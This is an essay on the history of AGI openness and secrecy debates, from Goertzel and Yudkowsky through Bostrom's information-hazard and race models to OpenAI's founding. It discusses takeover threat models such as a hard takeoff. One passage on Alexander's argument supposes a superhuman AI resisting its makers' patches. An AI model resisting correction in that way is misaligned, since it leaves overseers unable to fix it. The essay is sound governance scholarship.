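Goertzel's principled reasons for an open system were separate from his commercial reasons for a closed one. He gave the principled reasons most fully in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012), written with Joel Pitt, a colleague on OpenCog. They distrusted "self-appointed elite groups that claim that they know what's best for everyone", even saintly ones, and expected the world's collective intelligence to do better. They also cited Raymond's maxim that all bugs are shallow when enough people are looking, and argued that a closed project rarely gets criticism as thorough as a public one.

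They doubted that secrecy would even keep AGI out of the wrong hands. Outsiders might seize a secret project by force, its leaders might turn corrupt, or a member might defect for money or power. No group could be confident that it was immune to these risks.

Goertzel and Pitt called their preference for openness intuitive and said they would not try to argue for it rigorously. They acknowledged that terrorists might copy an open project and make something terrible from it. Plenty of dangerous knowledge was already public, and terrorists made little use of it, apparently because people who join such groups can rarely turn cutting-edge research into working systems. But Goertzel and Pitt could not say how far this protection extended, because "nobody really understands the social dynamics by which open technological knowledge plays out".

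The terrorist comparison also does not address Yudkowsky's main worry, which was capable, well-meaning engineers who did not understand what they were building. The shortage of skilled terrorists offers no protection against them.

Some of their safety proposals would be hard to maintain in an open project. They wanted the early stages of self-improvement to go slowly, with a lot of human involvement, but anyone with the code could remove such a restriction. They saw this problem in one case, that of an "AGI Nanny", a system that would police the world and hold back more advanced AI until people understood it better. They noted that a team building one might have to race a hastier team using another version of the same code. They also hoped that a community of AGIs with similar ethics would correct any member that went wrong, but accepted that this would not work against a hard takeoff.

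Goertzel and Pitt wanted AGI soon, for a reason almost opposite to the institute's. They argued that because computers and programming tools keep improving, the same AGI ideas would produce slower progress in 2012 than in 2022. Starting early would give people time to develop theories of AI ethics alongside working systems, while waiting would let a less scrupulous group rush ahead later with much better hardware.

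This is a serious argument about differential progress, because it does not treat every advance in capability as a loss for safety. Its weakness is that early success would also attract money and competitors. Goertzel and Pitt expected an "AGI Sputnik moment", after which governments would be eager to press on. They hoped more resources would then go to ethics as well, but gave no reason to think ethics would keep up with capability.

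### Could one project keep a decisive insight?

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff in 2008, one point at issue was whether important ideas always leak. If they do, a secret project loses outside help and gains little in return. The two discussed an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and comes out of hiding only when it can dominate most industries.

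Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to this in real life. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became dominant. Hanson thought a few more key insights would not have saved the team, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

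He listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when early wins make later ones easier. It is smaller when information leaks and when competitors share standards, because they can then understand and copy what leaks. Anyone who feared domination by a single project should therefore encourage leaks and shared standards.

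Yudkowsky accepted the list but gave more weight to the ability to turn output directly into greater ability, which Engelbart's team had lacked. He also thought people share less when their values differ or when they are racing for a single prize. Engelbart could happily show the mouse to other scientists, but rival AGI projects would have more reason to keep quiet. Both men could be right, because competitors may guard their AGI work more closely than Engelbart guarded his and still find that no single secret is enough.

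A LessWrong commenter sided with Hanson in a discussion of open development. He estimated that prediction was about 80% of the technical problem of machine intelligence, and said that keeping it secret was "just a fantasy" because every mobile device would soon use it to guess what people were typing. His view has held up well, since language models learn by predicting text and the basic method is public.

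### The Eurisko comment

Eurisko looked like an exception. Douglas Lenat wrote the program in the early 1980s to discover new rules of thumb, including rules for improving its own methods. It reportedly designed good circuits and helped Lenat win a wargame championship. He published papers about it but never released the source code, and almost thirty years later nobody seemed to have reproduced it.

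In *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a member of LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had helped start that year, proposed an open-source version of the program. He found it absurd that nobody had checked whether such an important result was an illusion. Published papers had not been enough for others to copy the work. After half an hour with Lenat's most detailed ones, he still could not work out what the program's main loop did.

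Yudkowsky wrote that he was "glad the source code isn't published" and that reimplementing Eurisko would be no service to humanity. He explained that a friendly AI would have to modify itself precisely, which required a precise theory of intelligence, whereas Eurisko combined whatever seemed to work. He did not think Eurisko was close to a hard takeoff, but he considered it a first step on "a path that leads to shattered planets".

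Another participant generalised the argument, saying that progress towards AGI was a step backwards unless safety work matched it, even if AGI was a hundred years away. On this view, a group could justify secrecy without believing that AGI was close. But the argument depends on nobody else finding the same idea during those hundred years, and on experiments with crude systems teaching nothing useful about safety.

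Other members disputed that second assumption. One wrote that the human brain is also a collection of improvised parts, and that a program with limited abilities would at least provide another example of how intelligence works. This objection now looks strong, because many safety researchers study trained models that nobody designed from a precise theory.

Some members also doubted that secrecy was worthwhile. One compared it to "security by obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works, which security experts generally distrust. He thought well-meaning researchers should know as much as dangerous ones so that they could prepare countermeasures. Another feared that talented people would avoid ambitious AI, and that humanity would then lack the technology to survive on a crowded planet with dwindling resources. This was close to Yudkowsky's argument in 2000 that AI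 was needed quickly as protection from another danger.

Another suggestion was that Yudkowsky could recruit bright young people away from working on programs like Eurisko by publishing what he had learned about the better approach. He replied that he had written up some of the concepts but needed to collect them in one place.

### What secrecy cost

In 2001, the institute planned for a private team to build a seed AI. In a February 2011 interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), it still described its outreach as groundwork for a future Friendly AI team.

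Later that year, someone on LessWrong asked what the Singularity Institute would do about its lack of rigour, and said that essentially no academics believed it was doing high-quality research. A participant in the thread, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor*, replied that the institute had no one with a PhD on staff and that Yudkowsky had done most of the relevant work. Yudkowsky had spent several years blogging and writing a book, partly to recruit a larger team, and was reluctant to release anything he thought relevant to building AGI. The participant concluded that recruiting and "policies of secrecy" were the main problems.

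The two problems were connected, because a researcher deciding whether to join the institute could not see its best work and would not be free to publish after joining. Another participant observed that years of blogging had apparently not produced a single full-time Friendly AI researcher for the institute. But the institute also paid modestly, and many AI researchers thought its subject was far-fetched, so it might have struggled to hire even if it had published everything.

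Donors had similar difficulties. In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, discussed the institute with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the institute's work, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The conversation and the emails that followed, published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), show how hard it was to assess a group with so little public output, though they do not deal with secrecy directly.

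Karnofsky said he was "struggling for a way to evaluate" the team. He reasoned that if it really had special insight into AGI, it should be able to publish or sell something harmless along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation. That would bring in money and prestige and test whether the team was any good. Tallinn compared this to demanding that people searching for a cure for a terminal illness also produce something useful in another field. He cared about the final result, and he could vouch from his own experience as a programmer that the staff were very intelligent. His judgment was probably the best evidence available, but it was useful only to donors who trusted him.

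Amodei had a more basic doubt: he thought the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI might not apply to whatever people eventually built. Tallinn had likened the institute's work to defusing a bomb, and Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one so unlike what they imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off. If so, the institute was giving up a lot to protect ideas that might not matter.

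In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long explanation of why GiveWell did not recommend the institute. He argued, among other things, that it had passed up chances to test itself through achievements that outsiders could recognise. It could have done this without dangerous research.

By then the institute was already becoming more open about itself, in ways that did not require it to release ideas for building AGI. The Singularity Institute (2011) released a strategic plan that August as part of "an overall effort to increase transparency". Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November, wanted the institute to publish in mainstream journals. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he argued that papers would make it more credible, persuade some donors, save staff from answering the same questions repeatedly, and help other researchers understand the problems.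 He later said that the institute had more peer-reviewed publications coming in 2012 than in all previous years combined.

It was harder to decide whether strategy should be discussed openly. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had taken part in these discussions for years, wanted people to work out in public how they should "nudge the future" towards a good outcome. A series of LessWrong posts took up his question, on the grounds that it needed a wide range of expertise. One participant in a related discussion thought talking about strategy would attract useful people who were less mathematical than those working on theory, but that there would be more "political chaos" around them. *Self-improving AGI* questioned whether to discuss the dangers openly at all. It considered such talk harmless while outsiders dismissed it as science fiction, but warned that they might feel threatened once AI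 improved.

### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hibbard, 2003: wealthy organisations will run the most powerful AIs, on computers costing around $5 billion | Correct; companies use data centres that cost billions |
| Hibbard, 2003: real machine intelligence is decades away, and pressure to regulate will become serious only when it appears | Roughly correct; political interest rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 |
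| Yudkowsky, 2003: people with enough computing power may create AI without understanding it, and might destroy the world | Developers only partly understand their largest models; the catastrophe has not happened |
| Goertzel's nonprofit, 2004: with $80,000, Novamente will control a character in a simulated world by the end of 2005, and larger funding will follow | Goertzel and Pitt were still developing AI-controlled game characters in 2012 |
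| Amodei, in Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011: within a few years a company such as Google or Facebook may change how people think about intelligent systems | Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017 |
| Tallinn, in the same exchange: at least a 10% chance of AGI within two decades | The period ends in 2031 |
| Goertzel and Pitt, 2012: governments are very unlikely to ban AGI development | No government has banned it |

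Karnofsky and Tallinn also disagreed about what an AGI would look like. Karnofsky expected something like Google Maps, which recommends a route but does not drive the car. He thought connecting such a system to act by itself would be "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Tallinn thought a programmer could do it with a simple loop that repeatedly queried the system for the next action and carried it out. Tallinn was right about this. After companies built language models that answered questions, developers soon connected them to other software in much the way he described.

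Hibbard's forecasts have generally held up better than Yudkowsky's objections to them. AI has entered society gradually, and several companies have had systems of similar ability, two assumptions that Yudkowsky rejected in 2003. But Yudkowsky was right that developers might create powerful AI without understanding it, and this weakens Hibbard's case for open designs. Hibbard expected outsiders to find flaws by reading a design, but most of what matters in a modern model is in the weights, which even its makers cannot easily read.

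## 2011 to 2017: the theory of when sharing research is harmful

Between 2011 and 2017, Bostrom and his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute drew on nuclear history, biology and economics to try to develop a general account of when true and useful research does more harm than good, something neither Yudkowsky nor Hibbard had.

### How true information can do harm

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. He had a draft of the paper by 2009. His list of hazards was long, but three of them bear most directly on AI research:

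- **Data hazard:** specific details create the risk. Bostrom's examples were the genetic sequence of a deadly virus and the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. In AI, the closest equivalents are source code and trained weights.
- **Idea hazard:** a general idea is enough, because capable people can work out the details. The idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission was one example. Simply showing that something is possible can also help others to repeat it.
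- **Attention hazard:** the information is already public, but someone draws attention to it. There are countless ways to do harm, so a discussion of the most effective ones saves an attacker a long search.

Each hazard calls for a different precaution. A laboratory can avoid a data hazard by withholding its code, but if it demonstrates what the code can do, rivals still learn that the goal is within reach. Knowing this is not always enough to help them, as people who hoped to reproduce Eurisko found.

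Secrecy can itself create an attention hazard, because an adversary who notices someone trying to hide information may conclude that the information is valuable. Bostrom's example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Bostrom also described a development hazard, in which progress in a field gives people dangerous new abilities even if they have no particular enemy. This hazard is closest to Yudkowsky's fear of well-meaning engineers who do not understand what they are building. Much of the physics behind the atomic bomb came from people who entered the field for the joy of discovery.

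He also considers a country that is far ahead in weapons research but can keep secret only about one generation of weapons beyond what its enemy has. Inventing faster would not lengthen its lead but would give both countries more destructive weapons sooner. It does best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. If AI research leaks in the same way, a laboratory that hides its results but works as fast as possible gains little safety from hiding them.

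The main objection to acting on this theory is that secrecy benefits the people who control the secrets. Bostrom quoted Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that insiders gain status from access to secrets and so tend to see publication as a threat. Kantrowitz argued that openness in peacetime strengthens a country even in purely military terms, and even if its rivals do not reciprocate.

Bostrom wrote that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, and that society may invest too little in spreading knowledge even after accounting for the harm. He ended with two possible policies and did not choose between them. One was to let outsiders help decide which fields to promote or leave alone, since scholars are biased towards their own. The other was to defend free inquiry without exceptions, because norms of truth-telling are fragile and every convenient exception weakens them.

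The paper gave advocates of secrecy terms for the harms that sharing information can cause, but it did not show that secrecy was justified. Almost any result worth knowing can help someone do harm, so calling a result an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it.

### Why the order of discoveries matters

One way to decide whether to share a result is to ask what it would protect against and what it would make more dangerous. Bostrom had proposed this in *Existential Risks* (2002) as "differential technological development", which meant slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies.

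He started from the premise that bans are unreliable. If a technology is profitable and needs no rare materials or large factories, somebody will probably develop it even if it is banned. With a self-replicating weapon, a single violation might be fatal. But people may still be able to influence which technology comes first, for instance by developing vaccines and sensors before anyone can engineer a dangerous virus.

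The order in which technologies arrive matters even if they all arrive eventually. Suppose a weapon would arrive in 2035 and the defence against it in 2040, leaving people exposed for five years. Bringing both forward by a decade would still leave people exposed for five years, but bringing only the defence forward, to 2034, would prevent the exposure.

In 2012 Muehlhauser and Salamon, both at the Singularity Institute, applied this reasoning within AI research in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They wanted work on AI safety to outpace work on AI capability so that the first AI to surpass humans would be safe, and they warned that there might be no second chance.

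Ten years earlier, Bostrom had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion about AI from the same principle. He had listed superintelligence among the technologies worth getting early, arguing that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and that it could help with other dangers, including nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had reasoned in much the same way in 2000. People applying differential progress therefore cannot decide whether to speed AI up until they have judged which danger comes first and whether delay would make AI safer.

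Much research advances safety and capability together, and this is the most serious practical difficulty. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom described developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral, except that they are useful in responsible hands. For AI, a better test is how much time a result saves each side. If publishing it saves safety researchers three months and capability researchers one, safety gains two months on capability, and it loses two if the numbers are reversed. Somebody has to estimate both numbers before publication, but the people who know the result best usually want credit for it, which gives them a reason to favour publishing.

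Even a result that saves safety and capability research the same amount of time may do harm if safety also depends on things researchers cannot speed up. Bostrom later pointed out that faster AI progress leaves less time for institutions and international coordination to improve. He also thought that the safety field was probably growing faster than the capability field in the mid-2010s, so a delay would increase safety's share of the work. He added that this holds only if the safety field's growth does not depend on AI progress. That condition is doubtful, since impressive AI systems are one reason people become interested in safety.

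*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason to go slowly. Much safety research consists of evaluating risks, and when developers hurry, researchers have less time to study AI at each level of capability before the next arrives. This is compatible with Goertzel and Pitt's 2012 argument that researchers would learn about AI ethics by working with real systems. If researchers need both capable systems and time to study them, a long series of small advances is safer than a sudden leap, whether the leap happens in public or in secret.

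### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

Developers may be unable to go slowly if they are racing one another. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of a race to create the first AI, in which each team can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. The model has four main quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability. Each team's value is random and lies anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, with equal probability.
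- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so it seldom changes which team wins when *µ* is large.

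Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. They considered three situations: when nobody knows any team's capability, when each team knows only its own, and when every team knows every team's capability.

Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2. Suppose first that neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, and that both choose complete safety. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. Winning is worth about 1 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry a 1% risk of disaster, so it also loses 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to cut safety and the risk of disaster is zero. In general, teams that don't know any capabilities choose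 *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that formula gives more than 1.

If each team knows its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/2 in this example, so weaker teams take larger risks to compensate. The stronger team still wins, but when both teams are weak, the winner has also taken a large risk. The overall risk of disaster is one in three.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety level depends only on the gap between them. The highest level it can choose without giving the other team a reason to cut its own precautions and overtake is the gap divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster, while one who is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe. The average risk over all possible gaps is 5/12, or about 42%.

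The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for this case and some others:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*µ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of the teams' progress raises the risk because a leader that learns the race is close cuts safety to stay ahead. Discovering a large lead does not make up for this, because the gain in safety stops once the team is completely safe.

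Complete ignorance is always the safest situation in the model, but public knowledge of capabilities is sometimes safer than private knowledge. In the fourth row, where enmity is lower, the risk is 42% with public knowledge and 56% with private knowledge. Real developers know something about their own capabilities, so their choice is usually between these two. Armstrong and colleagues defended the case of complete ignorance by saying that AI researchers in 2013 knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. That defence is weaker now because developers routinely measure their models against one another's.

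The results also depend on several other assumptions:

- The first AI decides the outcome, so coming a close second has no value of its own.
- Every precaution slows a team down, and at the same rate. In practice, some safety work also makes a product better.
- Teams judge the risk correctly. A team that underestimates it would cut safety further.
- Each team chooses its safety level in isolation and cannot make a binding agreement with the others.

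The last assumption matters most for openness, because developers who agree to slow down need to know whether the others are keeping their word. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Secrecy is the danger in that setting because hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

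Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the effect of disclosing capabilities depends on how evenly matched the rivals turn out to be. States may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or harder if they learn that they are close.

It is also uncertain whether close races are the most dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development over safe development. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, similarly implies that the risk shared by bitter enemies can fall if the weaker side catches up. Sharing technology with a desperate laggard might therefore make it more careful.

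*The IAEA Solution* describes a possible bargain in which a leader shares some technical discoveries and a laggard agrees not to pursue a more dangerous technology. When the rewards for winning are high, this works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small.

Armstrong and colleagues did not recommend general secrecy either. They suggested sharing discoveries and merging projects to reduce enmity, and warned that secrecy can interfere with trust. Sharing a discovery may reduce enmity, bring in more competitors and reveal a team's capability at the same time, and the model does not show which effect is largest. Its percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates of the real danger of an AI race.

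### The most optimistic group decides

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that a dangerous release becomes likely when each group can act alone, even if the groups are not rivals and want only the common good.

One of their examples was the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how it worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Then staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. A less contested example was Thomas Austin, who introduced rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so, but it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

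Suppose ten groups have the same research result, and releasing it would do more harm than good. Each group independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the release to be safe. The chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 65%. For *N* groups with an error rate of *p*, the chance of a release is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Each group in this example is right nine times out of ten. If one of them decides never to release the result, the chance of a release falls only to 61%, because any of the other nine might still release it. One careful group can therefore achieve little unless the others also become more careful.

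The 65% figure depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. AI researchers read the same papers and move between the same employers, so they probably share many of their errors. If all ten groups always made the same mistake, the chance of a release would be only 10%. With partly shared errors, the chance would be between 10% and 65%, so the problem remains but is smaller than in the simple calculation.

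A group can also correct for the problem on its own. In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize, so sensible bidders bid less. Similarly, a group deciding whether to publish can ask what it should believe if it is the most optimistic group. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the caution needed in one example, where the true values and the errors in the groups' estimates both followed a standard bell curve. With four groups, each should act only if it estimates the benefit to be at least one standard deviation above zero.

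They also suggested that the groups discuss the decision, although telling the others about a secret may amount to releasing it. Alternatively, each group can keep its own opinion but leave the decision to a vote or an existing authority. American biologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until a conference at Asilomar had agreed on guidelines.

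It is not obvious who should take part in such a vote. If only the groups able to release a result can vote, the vote excludes anyone who thought the research too dangerous to start. For AGI, this rule would give the decision to the people most inclined to build it. Bostrom and colleagues noticed this problem but did not resolve it.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" treats an objection from history as the most serious. Much progress came from people who defied their peers, and a rule of conformity might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. The paper replies that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. It also suggests that scholars used to be too deferential, so a tendency to act alone was a useful correction, and that scientists need this correction less now that they win prizes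 for originality. This second reply is plausible for AI research in 2016, when the leading companies published much of their work, but less convincing for a field in which most groups already prefer secrecy.

The same mathematics can also support an argument against secrecy. If a useful step needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic group can block it, so useful steps are taken too rarely. For example, laboratories that shared safety information only by unanimous consent would probably share too little of it.

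### Openness by type and by time

Bostrom brought these arguments together in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, first issued as a technical report in 2016. He was partly responding to the recent founding of OpenAI, which had made openness part of its brand. He thanked DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, for their comments, so while their researchers were still publishing, the heads of a leading laboratory knew the case for becoming less open later.

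He thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the short term. Free code and published methods let more people use existing technology at little cost, and he expected the economic benefits to outweigh harms such as lost jobs. He made an exception for work such as code for autonomous weapons, but observed that most basic AI research is too general for anyone to release only the parts with good uses. He did not examine marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do. This concept became central to later disputes.

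The long-term effect of openness on research is less certain. Temporary control of an idea lets a company profit from it, which encourages investment, so a law that forced every developer to be open might reduce research. A single laboratory that chooses to be open is less likely to have this effect, although Bostrom cited an economic model in which even charitable free research can displace more commercial research than it adds. His best guess was that voluntary openness speeds up AI, especially when the shared work is theoretical.

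He thought this general acceleration mattered less than the effect of openness on the last stage of a race. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. A leader then could not pause for safety work, or accept a safe AI that performed worse, without losing its place. Bostrom imagined a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A coalition with a long lead could use it while looking for something better, but a developer whose rivals were just behind could not. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

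Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, argued that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI." Bostrom agreed that openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise AI's benefits, but he feared a world in which many independent powers have advanced technology and nobody can coordinate them. He argued that if a destructive organism became cheap to engineer and expensive to defend against, somebody would eventually release one.

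He concluded that a closer race was probably bad for anyone who mainly wants to reduce the risk of extinction, but thought it could be good for people who care mainly about those now alive. A future civilisation's resources may be so vast that getting some share matters far more to a person than getting a large one, and a closer race makes it more likely that many people get a share.

The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that the leader would use a long lead to pause for safety. The lead makes a pause possible but gives the developer no reason to take one, and the developer might instead use the time to gain power, as Hibbard had warned in 2008. Bostrom's case for closing the later stages is therefore only as strong as the reasons for trusting whoever is ahead. Secrecy is also meant to calm the race, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that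 racing itself promotes secrecy and makes it harder to debate the risks publicly.

Bostrom reached different conclusions about other kinds of openness:

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's view of the long-term effect | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Probably harmful near the end of the race | A closed leader may use its lead for power instead of safety |
| Capability levels and forecasts | Mixed: society can prepare, but the race may get worse | Rivals may need this knowledge to trust a promise to slow down |
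| Safety methods and known risks | Clearly good if they reveal little else | Many safety methods also make AI more useful |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good | A developer can misstate its goals or change them |

Openness about capability also has political effects. It shows a government that wants to take control of AI when and where to step in. Openness about code makes such a takeover harder, because it spreads the technology among more groups and countries. Some developers might prefer to inform only officials and experts, because they expect a public debate to be more heated than informative. Bostrom contrasted this with the view that the stakes are too high to leave the decision to programmers, executives and officials.

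Bostrom rated openness about goals most favorably because it can reduce enmity between developers. A developer that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners on safety. Stated goals are weak evidence by themselves, so he also proposed measures that are harder to reverse, such as joint research and owning shares in one another's companies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) later used the 2013 race model to study a related measure, a commitment by AI companies to share extremely large profits.

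Bostrom suggested that a project might start open and close later, but he added in a footnote that if opening a closed project is easier than closing an open one, starting closed keeps more options available. Recruiting was a reason to stay open in the meantime. Researchers like to publish, and Bostrom's 2011 paper had noted that serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves. One way for safety researchers to overcome that fear was to publish in academic journals.

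### Predictions the theory made

Nobody can check the percentages in the race model, because doing so would take many AI races, some of them ending in disaster. But the five works do imply some things that later events could support or contradict:

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Showing that something is possible helps others repeat it, even without the details (2011) | Capable rivals fail for years to match a publicly demonstrated ability |
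| Hostile developers who know they are close take fewer precautions (2013) | Developers keep their precautions, or add to them, as rivals draw level |
| The more groups that can release a disputed result, the likelier it is that one of them will (2016) | Many groups hold the same result and all of them withhold it |
| Sharing algorithms brings more developers near the front and leaves computing power and data as the main differences (2016) | Methods are public, but a developer stays far ahead without having more of either |
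| Laboratories that let researchers publish have an advantage in hiring (2016) | Secretive laboratories hire the best young researchers just as easily |

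## 2015 to 2018: OpenAI promises openness, then limits it

OpenAI began as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015, shortly before Bostrom published his paper on openness. Elon Musk co-chaired it with Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Both men thought AGI could be very dangerous, and they proposed openness as a way to make it safer.

### Many AIs instead of one

Musk and Altman explained their reasoning in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander quoted the interview and replied to them in *Should AI Be Open?*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. Musk said the choice was between many AIs and a small number, and that "probably many is good." Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said everyone, not just Google, would be able to use the result. He promised that "any of the work that we do will be available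 to everyone."

Levy asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and together keep the bad ones in check, and that many AIs would do the same. He was more afraid of a single, vastly more powerful AI that went wrong or fell into the wrong hands, with nothing to counteract it. His answer assumes that no AI becomes far more powerful than the rest, and that AIs generally do what their owners want.

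The founders' sense of urgency came from competition with Google. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence posted on LessWrong. In February 2016 Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

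In private, the founders had never planned to release everything. In June 2015 Altman proposed an "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk agreed. In November Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Researchers' contracts would mention the rule. A few weeks later, Altman described a much broader policy to Levy.

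### Alexander's objection

Alexander thought Dr. Evil was the wrong person to worry about, because it would be a pleasant surprise if anyone could control the first superintelligent AI. He described a race between two other developers. Dr. Good knows a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral does not worry about this and wants to finish first.

Dr. Amoral works faster because he skips the testing. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him a lead. If Dr. Good publishes his results, he loses that lead, and the most careless person in the world decides how fast AI advances. This argument fails if any of its three premises is false.

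The first is a hard takeoff. Alexander pointed out that evolution took about 20 million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands of years passed between spears and nuclear weapons. He suspected that once researchers understood the basic principles, perhaps well enough to build an AI as clever as a cow, they could reach human level by simulating more neurons. A further tenfold increase might then make the AI superhuman. Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made the most sense if progress was gradual.

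Alexander also assumed that controlling a powerful AI is hard and that nobody yet knew how. After years of engineering work and use by tens of millions of people, Google Maps still occasionally directed someone over a cliff. Google can patch its maps, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist a patch. Testing an AI as intelligent as a cow would also reveal little about how it would behave once it was superhuman. But if control is easy, Dr. Amoral's AI will do what he wants, and his carelessness is no longer fatal. Alexander thought there would still be a case for secrecy if a hard takeoff produced an obedient AI, but only because Dr. Evil would then be a real danger.

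The third premise is that a careless team can use what a careful team publishes. In Alexander's story, Dr. Amoral downloads the plans, puts them into his supercomputer and flips the switch. That works only if the plans contain nearly everything he lacks, and not if he also needs a data centre he cannot afford or the experience of the people who wrote the plans. The story also assumes that Dr. Good is ahead. If Dr. Amoral is likely to finish first, hiding Dr. Good's work does little to stop him.

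If the three premises were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be about 34%. That would have been more than enough for Alexander's argument, because he was comparing probable human extinction with harms he considered far smaller. He noted that Microsoft had dominated operating systems without taking over the internet, and that governments can break up or regulate a company that becomes too powerful. He said OpenAI needed "a much stronger case" that concentrated power was the worse danger.

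This dismissal of concentrated power is the weakest part of his essay. If a hard takeoff left governments no time to deal with a runaway AI, it would also leave them no time to restrain the company that owned an obedient one. Alexander replied that even a world run by Google would be much better than extinction. That is true, but he did not say how likely each outcome was.

Alexander ended by wondering whether careful people had started OpenAI in desperation because they could not otherwise keep up with careless ones. He hoped it had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly." Altman had proposed such a process a month earlier, but Alexander could not have known that.

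### The open side answers

In 2016 Hibbard, Goertzel and others published an article and petition calling for transparency about how AI works and what people use it for. Critics objected that open code would help dangerous people, and some cited Alexander.

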